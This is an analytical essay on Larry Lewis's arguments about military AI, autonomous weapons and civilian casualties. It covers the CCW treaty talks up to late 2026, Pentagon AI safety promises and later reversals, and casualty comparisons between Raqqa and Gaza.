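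Some critics also distrust the promise of accuracy. The Pentagon's AI strategy predicted that AI would reduce civilian casualties by making missions more precise. *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry*, from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, calls this prediction "the talk that is worrying." The group quotes the campaigner Mary Wareham, who feared autonomy creeping into conventional weapons more than "walking, talking terminator robots." Lewis therefore did not address the fears of campaigners like her when he urged people in Geneva to rethink their idea of "evil killer robots." His drone study supports the group's distrust of claims about precision, because it found that faith in a precise weapon had made its users careless.

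The United States was making much the same argument as Lewis. Its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, called using the technology for humanitarian benefit one of the principal challenges facing the talks. Human Rights Watch had already urged states not to let long discussions of acceptable technology distract them from legal limits. A government that wants to keep its options open has a reason to prolong such discussions, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

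### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3. Evidence for AI that helps people avoid mistakes is not evidence for weapons that choose their own targets. A program that warns a crew about children on a ridge leaves the decision with the crew, so a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not apply to it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that crews mistake civilians for fighters in 10 of every 100 cases and software does so in 5. Giving the decision to the software would halve the number of mistaken attacks. But if the crew and the software both had to agree before anyone could fire, and their mistakes were unrelated, a mistaken attack would happen in 1 of every 200 cases, a tenth of the rate for the software alone.

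In practice the gain would be smaller, because the crew and the software may be relying on the same blurry video. If the crew simply approves whatever the software suggests, the rate goes back to 5 in 100. Requiring agreement would also let more real fighters escape, which would matter to commanders. Still, the example shows that human control over the decision to fire can be well worth keeping, even though people make mistakes. One Slashdot commenter thought Lewis was proposing this arrangement, with the system acting as a fail-safe after a person had chosen the target. If Lewis meant this, he disagreed with supporters of a ban much less than he thought.

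The success in Afghanistan supports the same conclusion, because commanders added checks earlier in the process while soldiers still decided whether to shoot. It is good evidence for adding checks but no evidence for removing the last one. The ICRC had already taken the view, described in Lewis's report, that people should exercise control during development, when they activate the weapon, and probably over the final attack as well.

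Sometimes a person cannot make the final decision in time, as in Lewis's example of supersonic missiles that skim the sea towards a ship. It is reasonable to let a machine respond to those, and there are usually few civilians in the way. This supports an exception for missile defence, but it has little bearing on weapons that hunt people in a town.

Lewis also had no data on how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, and his report told states to collect it. Until they do, evidence that humans make mistakes does not show that machines would make fewer.

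More recent writing has not filled this gap. Wood (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misread the rule of distinction. He says the rule forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately, and that critics demand more of the weapons than this. He may be right about the law, but this would be an odd defence for Lewis to adopt, because Lewis's main finding was that forces trying to obey the law still killed many civilians by mistake. Lewis called compliance "necessary but not sufficient."

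### The talks in late 2026

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, interviewed government representatives from every UN regional group and found limited progress after more than a decade, with continuing divisions over definitions and regulation (SIPRI 2025). A narrow definition might exclude Lewis's munition because a person chooses where to send it, while a broad one would include it because its sensors select the target.

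The pace increased in September 2026, when the CCW's expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a new protocol during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

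The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is over three times the number that wanted a ban in 2019, though the two figures are not quite comparable, because a binding agreement could restrict some weapons without banning them all. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the United States and Russia, which have the technology, as reluctant.

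The conference ended on 21 November after talks that ran through the night. Its chair said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Farge (2026), in the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, described the outcome less favourably, as a pledge of further discussions that Russian opposition had weakened. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. States have not committed to a binding treaty, let alone a ban, and have not settled whether a person must approve each attack.

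## The 2019 War on the Rocks article and the promises governments made

In *AI Safety: Charting out the High Road*, which War on the Rocks published in December 2019, Lewis wrote that the Pentagon had promised to address the safety risks peculiar to AI and to use AI to protect civilians and friendly troops. He thought it had done little about either.

The Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, had just finished a year of work on principles for the ethical use of AI. The work included two practical exercises with department leaders, 13 meetings of a working group with members from partner countries, and dozens of research interviews. Lewis praised this work and complained that nobody had made a similar effort on safety.

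Lewis allowed for a few exceptions, such as a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build AI that can explain its results. The CNA report behind the article mentions another, on cyber security, at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The two projects touched on two of the three general risks that worried him, so "done little" was a bit harsh, though they hardly amounted to a plan.

### How firm the promises were

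*DOD Takes Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Cronk, 2019), the official announcement of the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, confirms the first promise. It lists "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of the strategy's five key points. Lewis liked the strategy at first. In February 2019 he told Axios that it took "a very strong stance" in favour of virtuous uses of AI, according to CNA's list of his press comments.

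Lewis lost patience ten months later. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had been working from a classified version of the strategy since June 2018, which gave it about a year and a half to act. Putting someone in charge of AI safety takes much less time than building a weapon, though a year and a half is still short for a department that, according to a figure in Lewis's August 2018 report, takes an average of 91 months to get a system from first analysis to initial use.

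It is less clear that the second was a promise. Lewis traced it to a paper his own delegation submitted to the CCW in 2017, the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which opens by acknowledging "both the challenges and opportunities" of the technology. By Lewis's account, the delegation went on to stress that autonomous weapons "carried promise" for protecting civilians. That describes the technology's potential but doesn't commit the government to act on it.

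A follow-up US paper in March 2018, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, was more explicit about limiting civilian casualties, but it too set out to identify "potential" benefits. The Pentagon's AI strategy is better evidence of a promise, because Lewis reports that it committed the department to developing applications that would reduce the risk to civilians.

Lewis could have made a stronger point about the CCW papers. The United States was using the humanitarian argument to resist a ban. A government that tells other countries not to ban a technology because it could spare civilians should be trying to use it that way, even if it never formally promised to.

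### Ethics, safety and two classes of risk

Lewis distinguished the ethical question of whether it is right to use AI in a certain way from the safety question of whether that use will kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by accident. He thought the safety question needed different experts, with more technical and operational knowledge. For example, a philosopher can help decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, but is unlikely to know how often a program mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in a dust storm.

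The distinction is useful, but it made the Pentagon's work look further from safety than it was. The board's principles already called for AI systems to be reliable, with safety testing throughout their life cycles. They also called for systems to be governable, so that people could shut down one that misbehaved. The Pentagon lacked somebody responsible for carrying out these principles.

In his article, Lewis cites "our most recent report" without naming it. This is almost certainly *AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy*, which he wrote for the office of the Chief of Naval Operations in September 2019, because the two share nearly identical sentences. He wrote in the first version of the report that a focus on ethics "will not address these issues in a satisfactory manner," but softened this to "will not necessarily" address them in a revision that CNA released a month later.

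The report divides the risks into those that come from AI technology in general and those that come from particular military uses:

| Source of risk | Example of what could go wrong | Who should deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: bias | Software learns prejudice from past decisions and applies it to detention or targeting | Government with industry and universities |
| Technology: unpredictability | An aircraft crosses a contested border for reasons nobody foresaw | Government with industry and universities |
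| Technology: tampering | An enemy corrupts the training data so that the software misses a threat | Government with industry and universities |
| Use: decision aids | A crew trusts a bad recommendation, or ignores a good one | The military, through experiments |
| Use: autonomous systems | A weapon fires on friendly troops because nobody told it where they were | The military, through experiments |

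Lewis wanted people to have "Goldilocks" trust in decision aids, neither too much nor too little. He described an experiment in which 40 people followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide. Even after it went the wrong way, moved in circles or shut down, they all followed it when an emergency seemed to break out. People can also misread a machine that is working. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading information about its altitude and identity.

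He listed nine ways to reduce the risks of autonomous systems. A navy defending a port, for example, could move its sensors to gain more time, have the system warn or disable an approaching ship before using lethal force, and program the system to return to a set place if an enemy jams its communications.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis's August 2018 report, had instead grouped risks by where a military could control them: in operations, in the institution (through training and testing, for example), or in law and policy. Lewis worried then that people were concentrating on the wrong dangers. As an example, he described a BP chief executive who made safety his priority and required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

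The 2019 scheme makes it clearer who has the expertise to fix each problem. But the classes of problem overlap. A crew may trust a program too much because nobody can explain its results. If industry handles explanation and the Navy handles trust, each could leave that problem to the other.

The War on the Rocks article also leaves out one of the best ideas in the 2018 report. Lewis had warned that AI could make targeting more like "signature strikes," in which the attacker does not know who the targets are but thinks they fit the pattern of a militant group. He wanted national policies to rule out AI in such strikes. Outsiders could have held the Pentagon to that specific rule, unlike a general request to take safety seriously.

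### The Pentagon and the technology industry

If companies have the expertise, the Pentagon needs their help, but Google had just withdrawn from Project Maven. Lewis (2019) addressed this problem in *Resolving the Battle over Artificial Intelligence in War*, published in the journal of RUSI, a London defence institute. He proposed a plan for dialogue between the Pentagon and industry to help them understand the risks and make military AI safer, though he thought each company should still decide for itself what to do.

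The Navy report includes figures from a draft of this article. In 2010 the five largest American technology companies spent six times as much on research and development as the US government spent on information technology research, and by 2018 they spent 15 times as much. These figures exaggerate the gap because they compare all the companies' research spending, including on consumer products, with one category of government research. But Lewis was right that the Navy could not do this work alone.

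### The same complaint without AI

Lewis had been making similar complaints about civilian casualties in general. In March 2019 the Trump administration revoked Section 3 of the 2016 executive order he had helped write. That section required an annual public estimate of civilians killed in counterterrorism strikes outside declared war zones.

In Just Security's *Reflecting on the Civilian Casualty Executive Order*, Lewis was surprisingly mild about this. Congress already required the Pentagon to publish more detailed figures, so the main loss was information about strikes by other agencies. He was more troubled that the government seemed to be ignoring Section 4, which told it to monitor trends in civilian casualties and adjust its operations. In January 2011, analysts noticed casualties rising in two types of operation in Afghanistan, and commanders made changes that quickly reversed the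 increases. By contrast, the rate of civilian casualties rose sharply in Iraq and Syria in 2017, a year after the order. The article does not discuss AI or give casualty totals.

Lewis was angrier after the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, called it "an honest mistake" and not negligence, in remarks that Common Dreams (2021) quoted from the Associated Press. In Just Security, Lewis applied the word "negligence" to the whole Defense Department, which he accused of failing to use feasible solutions, learn lessons, provide leadership or spend money. He and Said could both be right, since Said was talking about the crew rather than the department.

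Lewis has good evidence for the second charge because he had seen the same problems repeatedly in earlier incidents. A 2018 Joint Staff review, which relied largely on interviews with military personnel, nevertheless denied that misidentification was a significant problem. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski dissented in a footnote. After the Kabul strike, they offered to help with the investigation, but Lewis says the commander responsible ignored them.

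He also wrote that fewer than a handful of people in the department worked on civilian harm, although its budget exceeded $700 billion. He did not mention AI by name, but wrote that creative ways of using "emerging technologies" to protect civilians remained largely unexplored. The second promise, two years earlier, had concerned the same subject.

In March 2024 he applied the same standard to Israel. In Just Security's *Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*, Lewis disputed some commentators' description of Israel's precautions, such as phone warnings and evacuation orders, as the "gold standard." He argued that precautions don't merit that description unless the military checks whether they work and changes them when they don't, and he found no sign that Israel was doing this.

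He then compared Gaza with the American-led battle for Raqqa in Syria, which the Pentagon had considered bad enough to investigate. He started with about 29,200 reported deaths in Gaza up to 20 February 2024, then subtracted the 12,000 fighters Israel said it had killed and 1,838 deaths he would have expected without a war. He reported the result as about 15,700 civilian deaths, or 54 for every 100 air strikes. His inputs actually give about 15,400 and 53, but the difference is minor. The last row below uses Hamas's lower count of its dead fighters.

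| Battle and source of estimate | Civilian deaths | Air strikes | Deaths per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Pentagon | 178 | 10,663 | 1.7 |
| Raqqa, Airwars | 744 | 10,663 | 7.0 |
| Gaza, Israeli count of fighters | 15,400 | 29,000 | 53 |
| Gaza, Hamas count of fighters | 21,400 | 29,000 | 74 |

A more serious problem is that Lewis divided all the civilian deaths by the number of air strikes, although shells and ground troops also kill civilians. This makes the comparison rough, but the difference is large enough to remain despite this. Even if air strikes caused only half the deaths in the third row, the rate would be nearly four times the higher figure for Raqqa.

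Lewis does not discuss AI in this article either. That is a pity, because Israel's targeting software was the most important test yet of his hope that AI would make war safer for civilians, and few people were better placed to assess it.

### Does protecting civilians weaken an army?

In War on the Rocks, Lewis argued that safety was also good strategy. The United States developed precision weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Those weapons later let American forces use smaller bombs, locate targets better and predict collateral damage, which made their operations look more legitimate and gave commanders more freedom to act. Safe AI would also reassure the allies that the United States almost always fights alongside.

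The history doesn't quite support Lewis's argument that trying to be safer can make a force more effective. As Lewis later acknowledged, militaries bought precision weapons for their accuracy, so the example mostly shows that effective weapons can be made safer.

Lewis had such a case in the Navy report but left it out of the article. Special operations forces in Afghanistan reviewed how they chose targets because of concern about civilian casualties, and found weaknesses that both endangered civilians and caused missions to fail. After they fixed these, the rate of civilian casualties fell and more missions succeeded. Lewis gives no figures, and experience may have helped too. But the explanation makes sense, because a team that raids the wrong house frightens or kills a family and misses the man it was looking for.

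Critics doubt that this carries over to a big war. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel, argues that high-intensity combat against a comparable enemy will almost certainly need a different approach to civilian risk, since some harm may be unavoidable despite rigorous efforts. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that people judge Gaza against an idealised picture of Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the comparison does not hold for a high-intensity urban war against Hamas, a claim that directly challenges Lewis's use of Raqqa.

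A former commander of American troops in urban combat took the opposite view in War on the Rocks. He blamed the deaths in Gaza on how Israel chose to use force when it was uncertain, and thought uncertainty should make armies more careful.

The critics are right that the special operations case is weak evidence about a battle in which thousands of targets appear in a day. Waiting ten minutes to look again may do little harm on a planned raid but be fatal under artillery fire. But many of Lewis's proposals would sacrifice little military advantage in either setting. Better identification, for example, helps commanders avoid wasting a scarce missile on a bus, and it also prevents friendly fire. Military advantage and civilian protection conflict mainly when civilians are near a valid target, because sparing them may mean letting the enemy escape. Precision helps there, but someone still has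 to decide how much military advantage to give up.

### What the Pentagon did next

For a few years Lewis seemed to be getting much of what he had asked for. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five AI principles based on the board's, including the two on reliability and the ability to shut systems down. In January 2023 it revised Directive 3000.09 to require that autonomous weapons follow those principles, and set up a working group to support senior reviews. In 2024 the United States took a position very close to Lewis's idea of safety, telling the UN that the most important issue with these weapons was whether their users could rely on them to select and engage targets.

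The bigger change was the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. Lewis noted in his Gaza article that the Raqqa study he co-wrote had contributed to it. The plan included measures against misidentification, a problem the 2018 review had denied, and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders. On paper, it addressed most of his complaints about Kabul. But in a debate published as *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, the moderator described one criticism of such policies, that they were "no more than empty words."

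The second promise has produced far fewer visible results. The Pentagon wrote rules for making AI weapons safe, but there is little public evidence that it fielded AI designed mainly to protect civilians.

The Pentagon then began to reverse much of this progress. In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it moved to close the new center and the policy office responsible for civilian harm, even though Congress had written the center into law. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the AI the department buys. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In 2019 Lewis had instead proposed a dialogue in which each company would choose its own path.

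In his 2021 Kabul article, Lewis described how earlier work of this kind was lost. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set up a working group on civilian casualties in 2009 and led it for two years. The group was disbanded when casualties in Afghanistan fell, and it never produced the lasting changes it was meant to. Lewis called for stronger leadership and dedicated funding. The action plan provided both, but a new defence secretary could still undo much of it within months.
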